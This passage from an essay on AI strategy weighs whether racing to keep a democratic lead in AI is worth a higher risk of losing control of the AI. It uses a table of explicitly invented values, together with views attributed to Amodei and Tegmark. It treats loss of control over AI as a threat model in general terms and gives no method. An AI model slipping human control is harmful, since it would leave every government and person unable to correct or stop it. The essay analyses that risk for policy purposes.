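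The comparison shows less about control. Suppose that a controlled AI under democratic leadership is worth 10 and that losing control is worth 0, whoever built the AI. A determined effort raises the chance of a democratic lead from 50 to 80 per cent, but the rush makes losing control more likely. The table shows how much extra risk would cancel the benefit if the chance of keeping control without the rush is 80 per cent. All the figures are invented.

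| Value of a controlled AI under authoritarian leadership | Lowest chance of keeping control at which the effort is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 60 per cent |
| 8 | 75 per cent |

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control of the AI can accept a large increase in the risk of losing control, while someone who thinks it would be only somewhat worse than an American lead can accept very little. Rushing might also threaten democracy at home. In the middle row of the table, if rushing gave the democratic leader a one-in-five chance of becoming an autocracy, the chance of keeping control would have to stay at about 70 per cent, instead of 60, for rushing to be worthwhile.

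Advocates would object that a comfortable lead makes control of the AI more likely. Amodei hopes that chip controls will give democracies a "buffer" of a few years to build AI more carefully. If the buffer raised the chance of keeping control, the effort would be worthwhile in every row of the table. But he also writes that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead.

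If Tegmark is right that control fails whoever leads, comparing democratic and authoritarian leadership gives no reason to race, because neither government would be in charge. China's rulers would lose their power along with everyone else, which gives them their own reason to want limits. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop building AI, but he makes a partial exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Authoritarian governments presumably don't want to lose control of their own AI either, but each government may believe that only the other will lose control.
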